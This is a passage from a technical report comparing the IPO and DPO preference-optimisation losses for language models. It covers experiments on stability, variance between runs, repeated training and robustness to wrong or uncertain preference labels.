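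They tested the family on summarisation, with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained a policy with each loss for 20,000 steps at a range of settings and evaluated it every 2,000 steps. For all the losses, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The best results were similar and occurred at similar KL divergences. The squared loss peaked at a setting of about 1, which corresponds to τ = 0.5 here, and the logistic loss at about 10.

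The data from Tang and colleagues only slightly support the idea that IPO is steadier. KL divergence varied a little more with the logistic loss than with most of the other losses. The curves plot performance against KL divergence rather than training steps, so they cannot show which loss trains faster. The losses again performed about equally in a second evaluation with a different judge, and Tang and colleagues concluded that choosing the right setting mattered more than the choice of loss.

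### When the rejected answer becomes improbable

One argument for IPO starts from DPO's behaviour late in training. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO becomes unstable once the rejected answer is very unlikely. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities instead of the model's parameters. The derivative for the rejected answer is larger than the one for the preferred answer by a factor of π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x). If the preferred answer has a probability of 30% and the rejected answer 0.3%, the factor is 100.

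If τ is below 1, the derivative for the rejected answer grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, while the derivative for the preferred answer vanishes. Yan and colleagues infer that DPO eventually does little except suppress rejected answers. They think this helps explain likelihood displacement, because the two answers often share words and patterns.

IPO's derivatives, which they give in an appendix, contain the same factor. The factor arises because the margin is a difference between two logarithms, so it appears in the derivatives of every loss that depends only on the margin. IPO differs in that it raises the probability of the rejected answer again once the margin exceeds its target.

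The derivatives also overstate the imbalance, because training changes the parameters and not the probabilities directly. Changing a logit has little effect on a probability close to zero, which cancels the large derivative. Yan and colleagues' own calculation for single tokens gives gradients of similar size for the two answers. They accept that DPO may not be numerically unstable for a single token, but maintain that the effect still matters over a whole answer.

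The problem appeared in an experiment with a small neural network that chose among ten answers to each of four prompts. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the preferred answers first became more likely and then less likely, while the probability of two answers that never appeared in the training data rose. The effect was deliberately exaggerated by showing the network the same pairs far more often than a language model would normally see them.

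In another experiment, which is more informative about the shape of the loss, they trained a language model with 33 billion parameters on the same preference data both as a separate reward model and with DPO. DPO's accuracy fluctuated noticeably during training, while the reward model's was much more stable. Both methods use the logistic loss, so the logistic function alone cannot explain the fluctuations. A more likely cause is that DPO calculates its rewards from the probabilities of whole answers, which IPO does too.

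Yan and colleagues write that IPO and other variants lessen the problem, but the benefit is hard to see in their mathematics results. The table shows the share of the 33-billion-parameter model's answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Method | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| DPO | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| IPO | 30.0% | 80.5% |

MATH had 2,000 test questions and SuperCLUE-Math had about 1,100, so differences of 0.1 and 0.3 points are far too small to distinguish the two methods. Yan and colleagues report that DPO did better than IPO at writing poems, which had to follow strict rules of form and rhyme.

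### Repeating IPO on a model's own outputs

IPO's finite target applies to one round of training. Developers often run several rounds, in which the latest model generates new answers for raters to compare, and some also replace the reference policy with the latest model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied the effects of repeating IPO in this way. They assumed that each round finds the exact optimum, so any failure to converge comes from the repetition.

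Replacing the reference policy after every round removes IPO's protection against extreme policies. Suppose there are two answers, raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, and τ = 1. Each round multiplies the odds of A by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Starting from 50%, the probability of A is 57% after one round, 95% after ten and 99.8% after twenty. Chen and colleagues prove that if the answers have a consistent ranking, the policy eventually gives the top answer all the probability. IPO was designed to prevent this outcome, which occurs here even though one rater in five prefers B.

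Mixing the original reference policy with the latest one prevents complete collapse, but the final policy can still come arbitrarily close to always giving the same answer if τ is small or the reference follows the latest policy closely. A more diverse starting model does not solve the problem, because its influence shrinks each round.

If the preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability ½ + a. Let λ be the share of new answers that come from the latest policy, and let α describe how closely the reference follows that policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for full replacement. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy keeps oscillating if

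α² + (aλ/τ)²/3 > 1.

If the reference is fixed, all answers come from the latest policy and win probabilities are 80%, this happens when τ is below about 0.17. The common setting of 0.1 falls in that range. Another theorem guarantees convergence for the same example when τ is above about 0.26. Developers can also stabilise training by using more answers from a fixed source.

Chen and colleagues checked these results on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. Each table covered four answers to one prompt. They applied the formula for the IPO optimum 3,000 times to 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Oscillation and collapse both became stronger as τ fell or as the reference followed the policy more closely. The cycles are partly artificial, because the researchers picked a quality such as helpfulness at random for each comparison.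 The repeated updates also didn't involve a language model. They found the same two kinds of failure when they analysed DPO, so these results give no general reason to expect IPO to be more stable under repeated training.

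## Experiments that compare IPO with DPO

Most experiments that compare IPO with DPO measure the quality of the finished model. Very few repeat the training often enough to show how much either method's results vary between runs.

### Simulations with three answers

Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on a policy that chooses among a few fixed answers, with a separate logit for each. They trained it for 18,000 steps on batches of nine pairs and repeated each run with ten seeds. They used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

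The first dataset is the ranking mentioned earlier, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. DPO produced only A at every τ, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ grew. The table gives the exact solutions for this dataset when the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities.

| τ | A, IPO | B, IPO | C, IPO | A, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 100% |
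| 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 100% |

A real training run can only approach the 100% in the last column. Adam partly compensates for DPO's shrinking gradients, so a run with Adam gets closer to the extreme policy than one with plain gradient descent would in the same number of steps.

The ten seeds gave almost identical results, so the simulation shows that the two methods end training in different places, but not that they differ in variance. If anything, IPO should vary slightly more than DPO on this dataset. The margin of A over C is the sum of the other two margins, so the three cannot all equal the target. At IPO's optimum, the gradient with respect to each pair's margin is still a third of its initial size, and the pairs' effects on the policy cancel only on average. Random batches therefore keep disturbing the policy a little, whereas DPO's gradients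 fade away.

The seeds also changed only the batches, so every run used the same labels. IPO's provable advantage is that its solution changes less when raters relabel a pair, and testing that would have required new labels for each run.

A second simulation includes an answer that never wins. Azar and colleagues argue that this case is much more common in real data, because a small dataset contains many answers that appear only once. They report that DPO pushes the probability of such an answer to zero at every τ, while IPO lowers it by an amount that depends on τ.

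The dataset printed in the paper cannot produce this result. It contains only two comparisons, in which A and B each beat the other once. The two labels cancel and neither involves C, so both methods would stay at the reference policy. The printed list probably omits a comparison. If C also lost once to A, DPO would indeed eliminate C at every τ, while IPO would give C a probability of 0.3% at τ = 0.1, 23% at τ = 1 and 32% at τ = 10.

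### Why the methods chose different answers

The last simulation has four answers and no unanimous preferences. Each row of the table shows how often one answer beats the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 49.8% |
| B | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.8% |
| C | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 43.8% |
| D | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 68.8% |

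A, B and C beat one another in a cycle, and D beats all three. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose D and DPO chose A. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to A's 99% win rate against B. A 99% preference has log-odds of 4.6, compared with 1.1 for a 75% preference, so it has a much greater effect on DPO.

That explanation is incomplete. If every pair is equally common in the data, both methods rank the answers by their total wins, which puts D first. DPO's exact optimum at τ = 0.1 would then give D a probability above 99.9%.

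The two methods can disagree if some pairs are more common than others. By the same kind of calculation, DPO ranks A above D once the comparison between A and B is about 22 times as common as each of the others. DPO then fits the large gap between A and B more closely, partly by raising A. IPO would still rank D first, however common that comparison was, because its target margin for a 99% preference is only 0.49/τ, about twice the 0.25/τ for a 75% preference.

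Azar and colleagues list the preferences but not how often each pair appeared, so the cause is uncertain. They also report that DPO did not move towards the reference policy as τ grew. It would have done so with the exact preferences in the table, because none of them is unanimous. Both results would make sense if they trained on an uneven sample of labels in which some pairs happened to be unanimous.

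They describe these experiments as minimal and left tests on language models to later work.

### Online IPO

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* made such a comparison in 2024. The study tested online versions of both methods, which train on new answers instead of a fixed dataset. Each step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
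2. A separate preference model estimates the probability p that the first answer is better.
3. The loss treats the first answer as the winner with weight p and the second as the winner with weight 1 − p.

Generating answers this way changes what IPO optimises, because the rival answers now come from the policy itself instead of a fixed source and improve as it does. Training can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where the policy is the best reply to itself. The study also proves that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as the update from self-play, in which a policy learns by competing against a copy of itself.

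Online DPO and online IPO generally have different solutions. If there are only two answers, the solutions match only when raters are evenly split. Under the Bradley–Terry model, online DPO can converge to the standard RLHF solution.

The researchers took a policy with 770 million parameters that had already learned to summarise Reddit posts and trained it to summarise news articles. A preference model with three billion parameters supplied the probabilities. Another language model, PaLM 2, then judged which of two summaries was better.

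For each method, the researchers tried the same five values of τ between 0.1 and 10 and saved the model every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, which gave 75 candidates. They chose the candidate from each method that did best against a model trained with reinforcement learning. The best τ was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO.

They then trained each method again with three seeds and compared every seed of one method with every seed of the other, using 2,000 articles per comparison. IPO's summaries beat DPO's 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the nine comparisons. This is a clear win for IPO, though on one task and with a model that is very small by current standards.

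DPO's tendency to overfit unanimous labels probably does not explain the result. The loss in step 3 uses a probability, so DPO's best margin for a pair is finite unless the preference model is completely certain. The evaluation may have favoured IPO because it counted wins against another model's answers, which is close to what IPO optimises.

### Variation between seeds

The same experiment is one of the few that measure how much IPO and DPO vary between training runs of a language model. The win rate of one method against the other reflects the variation in both, so the next table gives each method's win rate against opponents that both faced, with the standard deviation in brackets.

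| Opponent | IPO | DPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% (2.4) | 40.0% (2.8) | 40.6% (2.0) |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% (3.0) | 52.0% (4.1) | 52.1% (2.9) |
| SLiC | 60.8% (2.5) | 49.3% (4.0) | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.1% (1.2) | 72.7% (2.0) | 72.8% (1.0) |

SLiC uses the hinge loss instead of DPO's logistic loss. IPO-MD is a version of online IPO that generates answers from a mixture of the current and reference policies. Nash-MD-PG is an earlier method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

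IPO's results varied less than DPO's against all four opponents, which is some support for the claim of lower variance. But the four comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same three IPO models and the same three DPO models. One unusual DPO run could have widened DPO's spread against every opponent.

The difference could also be due to chance. Against the reinforcement-learning model, the standard deviations were 2.0 and 1.2 points, a variance ratio of 2.8. With nine independent results for each method, the ratio would have to exceed about 4.4 to be significant at the 5% level. The data here are closer to three independent results for each method, and with three the ratio would have to exceed 39. If the real ratio is 2.8, an experiment would need about 30 training runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

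SLiC's spread was slightly smaller than IPO's against each of the three opponents they shared, although its win rates were almost the same as DPO's. This makes it harder to argue that the squared error is why IPO varied less than DPO. If the pattern is real, it suggests that DPO's logistic loss is unusually variable in this setting rather than that IPO is unusually steady.

The study gives a condition under which contrastive methods, which use both answers in a pair for each update, have lower gradient variance than methods that use only one. IPO and DPO are both contrastive, so the argument gives IPO an advantage over Nash-MD-PG but not over DPO.

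The two methods behaved very similarly when τ was small, but IPO's score fell much faster as τ grew. Online IPO also needed more training steps to reach its best score when regularisation was stronger. By this measure, IPO is more sensitive to τ, at least when τ is set too high.

Both methods did much better when trained online than on a fixed dataset. The researchers note that the task strongly favoured online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries.

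### Updating the reference policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, compared larger models trained on fixed datasets to test whether DPO and IPO improve if the reference policy changes during training. They tried soft updates, which blend the current model's parameters into the reference policy after every step, and hard updates, which replace the reference policy with the current model at regular intervals.

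The main tests used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters in two settings. The first started with the base model, fine-tuned it on example conversations, and then trained it on preferences from UltraFeedback. The second started with Meta's finished chat model and trained it on pairs of its own answers, which a separate model had ranked. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions.

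| Starting model | Reference policy | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, IPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Fixed | 18.2% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 17.8% |
| Base | Soft updates | 27.3% | 29.5% | 21.3% | 19.4% |
| Base | Hard updates | 27.7% | 28.1% | 20.2% | 21.1% |
| Chat | Fixed | 40.3% | 35.6% | 32.6% | 30.5% |
| Chat | Soft updates | 43.5% | 43.6% | 34.7% | 33.8% |
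| Chat | Hard updates | 42.8% | 42.6% | 32.4% | 34.5% |

IPO scored higher than DPO in six of the twelve comparisons. With a fixed reference policy, DPO scored about four to five points higher on AlpacaEval 2, but IPO scored higher on Arena-Hard for the base model. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO, so the two papers provide only one comparison of ordinary IPO and DPO.

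The published standard deviations for AlpacaEval 2 are about 0.8 points for every model in the table. They appear to reflect the limited number of test questions, not repeated training, so these results measure final quality but not how much it varies between training runs.

Updating the reference policy helped IPO more than DPO, raising its AlpacaEval 2 score with the base model by up to 15.1 points, compared with 9.5 for DPO. One plausible reason is that ordinary IPO kept the policy too close to its starting point at the chosen τ. Each update resets the margins to zero, so the loss again pulls every pair's margin towards the full target of 1/(2τ), and the total change can exceed that value. Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that IPO loses its protection against extreme policies if the updates continue indefinitely, but a short run can stop before that becomes harmful.

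Smaller experiments gave less consistent results. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. They used 500 examples to compare each method with an updated reference model against the same method with a fixed one. Hard updates won more comparisons than they lost in five of six cases for both DPO and IPO. Soft updates did so in three of six for DPO and two of six for IPO. With 500 examples, the difference between the shares of wins and losses has a standard error of about four percentage points, so several of these results could easily change with a different sample.

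### Whether IPO avoids over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training moves a model away from the reference policy and makes its answers worse. IPO was designed to control that movement, so one might expect it to avoid the problem.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters at several values of τ and had GPT-4 score the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. With a fixed reference policy, quality eventually fell as the KL divergence grew, for IPO as well as DPO. When the reference policy was updated during training, the models reached a larger KL divergence before quality fell, and they achieved higher scores.

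A toy problem gave a similar result. The policy learned from preferred and rejected sequences, and other possible sequences never appeared in the data. Both DPO and IPO raised the probability of these unseen sequences, and updating the reference policy reduced the effect for both. The researchers ran DPO with 100 different seeds, far more than would be practical for a language model, but their aim was to study where the probability went, not to compare the spread of results under the two losses.

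Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that DPO's vanishing curvature is the cause. Once the margins are large, the loss becomes so flat that it is hard for training to reverse an early fall in the probability of the preferred answers. They suggest that something similar may happen with IPO. But IPO's curvature with respect to the margin is constant, so a flat loss cannot be the whole explanation. A more general cause is that neither loss directly controls the probability of answers outside the dataset.

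### Comparisons with more tuning

Differences in tuning could explain much of the disagreement between these results. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this problem by giving eight methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, the same starting models, data and tuning budget. The final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

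For each method, they tried at least six values of β (written τ here) and four learning rates, which makes at least 24 combinations. They did this in three settings:

- summarising Reddit posts with a Llama 3.2 model of three billion parameters, judged by GPT-4o on 500 examples
- following general instructions with the same model, measured by AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard
- following general instructions with a Llama 3.1 model of eight billion parameters, measured by the same benchmarks.

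They repeated the general setting with Mistral 7B and also tested mathematical reasoning with two Qwen 2.5 models.

After tuning, many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The most important difference between methods was whether their loss was pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss separately raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The pairwise methods, which include IPO and DPO, did better overall.

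Gorbatovski and colleagues think the reason is prompt-specific biases. If something about a prompt raises the scores of both answers equally, the difference between them stays the same, so it doesn't affect a pairwise loss such as IPO's squared error or DPO's logistic loss. They found that the methods differed mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

This is the most careful of the comparisons, and it does not support the idea that IPO produces better models than a well-tuned DPO. It does not settle whether IPO varies less between runs, because its research questions are about quality. Comparing each method at its best setting can even hide such an advantage. Suppose two methods have the same average score across 24 runs, but standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. By chance alone, the best run of the first will be about 2 points above the average and the best run of the second about 4,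 which makes the less predictable method look better.

A fair tuning budget matters more because the best τ varies widely between experiments. In the online experiment, it was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. For the Pythia models, *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* settled on 0.01 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO. Both values are a hundred times smaller, so a τ that works well in one setting may not work in another.

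In both studies, the best values of τ for the two methods differed by a factor of five. This is close to the factor of 4.6 that gives both methods the same margin when 80% of raters agree. That factor stays between about 4 and 5.5 for agreement from 60% to 90%. The match may be partly luck, since both studies tested only a few values, and the best settings in Tang and colleagues' experiment differed by a factor of 20. Still, the match is another reason not to compare the two methods at the same τ.

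### The starting model and the data

The history of DPO shows how much depends on choices other than the loss. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that the DPO paper came out in May 2023, but finding data and settings that worked well took until about the autumn. The loss did not change in those months. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* identifies the learning rate as a necessary part of scaling up DPO and suggests that something about the UltraFeedback dataset also helps.

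This history and the Llama 3 results fit the view, often associated with Lambert, that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. With a fixed reference policy, moving from the base Llama 3 model to the chat model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 22.1 points for DPO and 21.2 for IPO, while switching between the two losses changed it by only 3.8 to 4.7 points. The chat model was also trained on different preference pairs, so the larger gains combine the effects of the model and the data.

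But that comparison understates how much the loss matters, because the scores include what each model could do before preference training. The base model started at 8.5% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO added 9.7 points and IPO added 5.9, about 60% as much. For the chat model, which started at 24.9%, IPO's improvement was about 70% of DPO's. A developer who has already chosen a model and a dataset would care about differences of this size. The stronger argument for Lambert's view is that these differences shrank or disappeared when researchers tuned the methods or updated the reference policy.

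Gorbatovski and colleagues prepared Llama 3.1 8B for preference training with different numbers of example conversations, from about 2,000 to 208,000. For most methods, 5–10% of the conversations was enough to reach at least 95% of the score from the full set. A modest amount of preparation therefore seems to matter, but adding more examples after that makes little difference.

To make the chat models in its collection *comparing dpo with ipo and kto*, Hugging Face tuned one seven-billion-parameter model on the same AI feedback with DPO, IPO and KTO, a method based on how people weigh gains and losses. Holding the model and data constant isolates the effect of the method, but only for that model and dataset.

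Reliance on the same dataset limits the other comparisons too. Both papers by Gorbatovski and colleagues use UltraFeedback for their general tests, as do many experiments on DPO. If UltraFeedback suits DPO, as Interconnects suggests, these results may favour DPO more than results from other datasets would. Deliberately corrupting labels is one way to test the losses under different conditions.

Small differences on a single benchmark are also unreliable. Longer training did not clearly change the score of Zephyr, an early model trained with DPO, on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by a language model. Interconnects notes that MT-Bench variations of the size seen in Zephyr's tuning results are often thought to be within the noise. A developer who ran IPO and DPO once each on such a test could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the loss.

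## Wrong and inconsistent preference labels

Researchers use the word "noise" for at least three problems with preference labels. A rater may make a random mistake, such as clicking the wrong answer. Raters may disagree because they want different things, in which case no label is wrong. Raters may also share a bias, such as a taste for long answers, which pushes many labels in the same direction.

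Estimates of noise rates rarely separate these problems. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work estimating that about 25–30% of the labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset are noisy. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20–40% for both human and AI raters. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 UltraFeedback labels, though some of those disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes.

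Labels alone do not show whether raters made random mistakes or really disagreed. If everyone prefers A to B but 20% of the labels are wrong, the dataset looks the same as one in which 20% of raters prefer B, so DPO and IPO treat the two cases identically.

### How random flips change the margin

Suppose A is clearly better than B, many raters label the pair, and each label flips with probability ε. Then a fraction 1 − ε of the labels favours A.

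Putting that share into the earlier formulas for the best margins gives

- IPO: h = (1 − 2ε)/(2τ)
- DPO: h = log((1 − ε)/ε)/τ

The table shows both for τ = 0.1.

| Flip rate ε | IPO margin | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | ∞ |
| 10% | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Both margins keep the right sign as long as ε is below one half, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones. Flipped labels also make DPO's margin finite, while IPO's is finite even without them. When the margin for A is large, DPO's loss on a label for B is roughly τh, so even a few such labels make the total loss grow without bound as the margin grows.

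If raters already disagree, flipping a fraction ε of the labels shrinks all of IPO's margins by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. On average, this is equivalent to raising τ to τ/(1 − 2ε), for example from 0.1 to 0.167 when 20% of labels flip. This also holds for a neural network, because the average loss with flipped labels differs only by a constant from the average loss with the higher τ.

Flipped labels shrink DPO's margins more for strong preferences than for weak ones, which brings the margins closer together. When 20% of labels are flipped, a 60% preference keeps 59% of its log-odds, but a 99% preference keeps only 29%.

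These results assume that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general model with a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of labels for the shorter answer flip and 10% of labels for the longer one do. The shorter answer then gets 43% of the labels, and both IPO and DPO favour the longer one.

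### One label per pair

Most pairs have only one label, so a wrong label has no correct ones to offset it. If a network memorises the wrong label, IPO at τ = 0.1 stops at a margin of 5 in the wrong direction, which multiplies the odds of the worse answer by about 150. DPO keeps increasing the margin, and a margin of 20 would multiply those odds by almost 500 million.

A network may learn patterns that many pairs share before it memorises individual labels. Those patterns can lead it to favour the better answer even in a mislabelled pair, while the wrong label pushes it towards the worse one. If 20% of labels are wrong and every pair has reached the margin in the table, a wrong label pushes with 1.6 times its starting strength and a correct one with 0.4 times, in both methods. There are four times as many correct labels, so the total push from each group is equal and they cancel out.

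The methods differ at larger margins, because IPO's gradient has no upper limit. When the model favours the better answer by a margin of 20, the gradient from a wrong label is five times its starting size in IPO and 1.8 times in DPO. IPO gives the most weight to the labels that fit the model worst, and if the model is good, many of those labels are wrong.

Im and Li studied short training runs, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Their single guarantee for DPO, IPO and SLiC is that a model can still rank almost all new pairs correctly despite randomly flipped labels, provided that the data has clearly separated preferences and enough examples. When preferences are less clearly separated, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This factor is 1 for clean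 labels, about 2.8 at 20% flips and 25 at 40%.

They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B with all three losses for two epochs on Anthropic's persona datasets, which are cleaner than most preference data. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points and averaged ten runs at each step. Accuracy fell similarly for all three losses. It stayed high at larger shares of flipped labels for a trait whose positive and negative examples had very different internal representations (a separation of 18.3) than for one with similar representations (5.1).

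A chat version of the same model was more robust, and a smaller Llama model was less robust. So for random flips, the model and the data seem to matter more than the choice between IPO and DPO. But the experiment measured whether the margins had the right sign, which is weak evidence about the quality of generated answers.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Developers who expect random flips can change the DPO loss to allow for them. Let L be the DPO loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

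(1 − ε)L + εL′.

This treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, so even a single label has a finite best margin.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased. Its average over random flips is not the loss that clean labels would give. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the opposite loss instead:

((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, this is about 1.33L − 0.33L′. Labels are correct 80% of the time and flipped 20% of the time, so on average the terms for the wrong label cancel and leave the clean DPO loss.

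The same two corrections change IPO's target. Mixing the squared errors moves it to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), and subtracting them moves it to 1/(2τ(1 − 2ε)). The next table gives the best margins for a clear winner at τ = 0.1, with ε = 0.2 both in the data and in the correction. The middle column assumes that the network memorises a single label.

| Loss | One label | Many labels, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
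| DPO | ∞ | 13.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| Robust DPO | ∞ | ∞ |
| IPO | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Conservative IPO | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Robust IPO | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Robust DPO removes the bias, but this restores DPO's infinite margins. It also pushes harder than DPO on a memorised label, because at ε = 0.2 its gradient never falls below 40% of its starting strength. For IPO, both corrections are equivalent to changing τ, so a developer who has already tuned τ on noisy data gains nothing from adding either one with a single flip rate.

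Robust DPO also increases variance. For a fixed policy at ε = 0.2, flips cause 2.8 times as much variance in its loss as in DPO's, and 0.36 times as much in conservative DPO's. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for simplified policies that grows like √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Matching the bound at ε = 0 requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, the same factor as in Im and Li's analysis.

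In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on film reviews and the Helpful and Harmless dataset, robust DPO withstood added label flips better than DPO and conservative DPO. The test favoured robust DPO because the added noise matched the method's assumption. The flip rate ε is unknown in real data, and they suggest tuning it on held-out data. A wrong guess can also make the method treat real disagreement as labelling error. For example, if 20% of raters really prefer B, robust DPO with ε = 0.2 removes their influence.

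Other methods treat each pair separately. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that DPO handles flipped pairs poorly and adds a parameter that controls each pair's weight. PLC-DPO estimates the probability that each label is wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, its average estimate was 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unmodified one about 73% of the time, so this kind of detection is useful but far from reliable.

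### Soft labels

A soft label records the probability that A is better, such as 70%, instead of just recording that A won. If that probability is p̂, the IPO target becomes (2p̂ − 1)/(2τ), the same as when a share p̂ of many labels favours A. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5 when p̂ is 1, 2 when p̂ is 0.7 and 0 when p̂ is 0.5.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls this conservative IPO and proposes another way of using p̂. It replaces each answer's probability in the loss with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, which multiplies the margin by 2p̂ − 1. Applying this to conservative IPO gives

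(2p̂ − 1)² (h − 1/(2τ))².

The target is back at its full value, but uncertain pairs get less weight. The weight is 0.81 for a 95% preference, 0.16 for a 70% preference and 0.01 for a 55% preference. The weights would not change the final result if a network could fit every pair exactly, but they matter when fitting one pair worsens the fit to another or when training is short.

The study trained a small PaLM 2 model on six datasets. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied the soft labels, and the ordinary DPO and IPO runs used the same labels rounded to binary ones. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat the larger model's.

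| Dataset | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO | IPO | Conservative IPO | Geometric IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |
| Planning | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Planning, no labels of 80% or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
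| Planning, mostly uncertain labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 61.0% |

Geometric averaging improved both methods on every dataset, whereas changing the target mostly made them worse. Conservative DPO predicted preferences well but produced worse answers. The study's explanation is that a model can match the preference probabilities accurately even when its most likely answer has a low reward.

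IPO beat DPO by 3.5 to 5 points on the first three datasets and lost by 24 to 37 points on the planning ones. Its planning scores were not far from the starting model's 47.7%, so something other than the labels, such as the training settings, may have limited them. The same model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the labels are never wrong by the judge's standard, and the experiment only tests how the methods handle uncertain preferences.

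### Vote counts

Some datasets record how many people voted for each answer. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, turn these counts into soft labels for both DPO and IPO. If the answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the estimated preference for the first is

p̂ = (v₁ + c)/(v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

The constant c works like extra votes for each side and keeps the estimate near 50% when there are few votes. Cho and colleagues set it to 1. Their vote-weighted version of IPO uses the target (2p̂ − 1)/(2τ). The table shows this target for three pairs of Reddit comments at τ = 0.1.

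| Votes | Estimated preference | IPO target | Vote-weighted IPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 91% | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 14 to 9 | 60% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 to 14 | 52% | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Cho and colleagues trained two models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit posts and comments. They set β (τ in this report) to 0.1 throughout and tried two flip rates for the conservative and robust methods. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the win rates on new posts from the same source and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

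| Method | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit | Pythia 2.8B, AlpacaFarm | LLaMA 7B, Reddit | LLaMA 7B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.3 | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 50.2% | 49.9% | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Vote-weighted DPO | 53.4% | 57.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| IPO | 50.9% | 56.4% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| Vote-weighted IPO | 54.8% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 51.7% |

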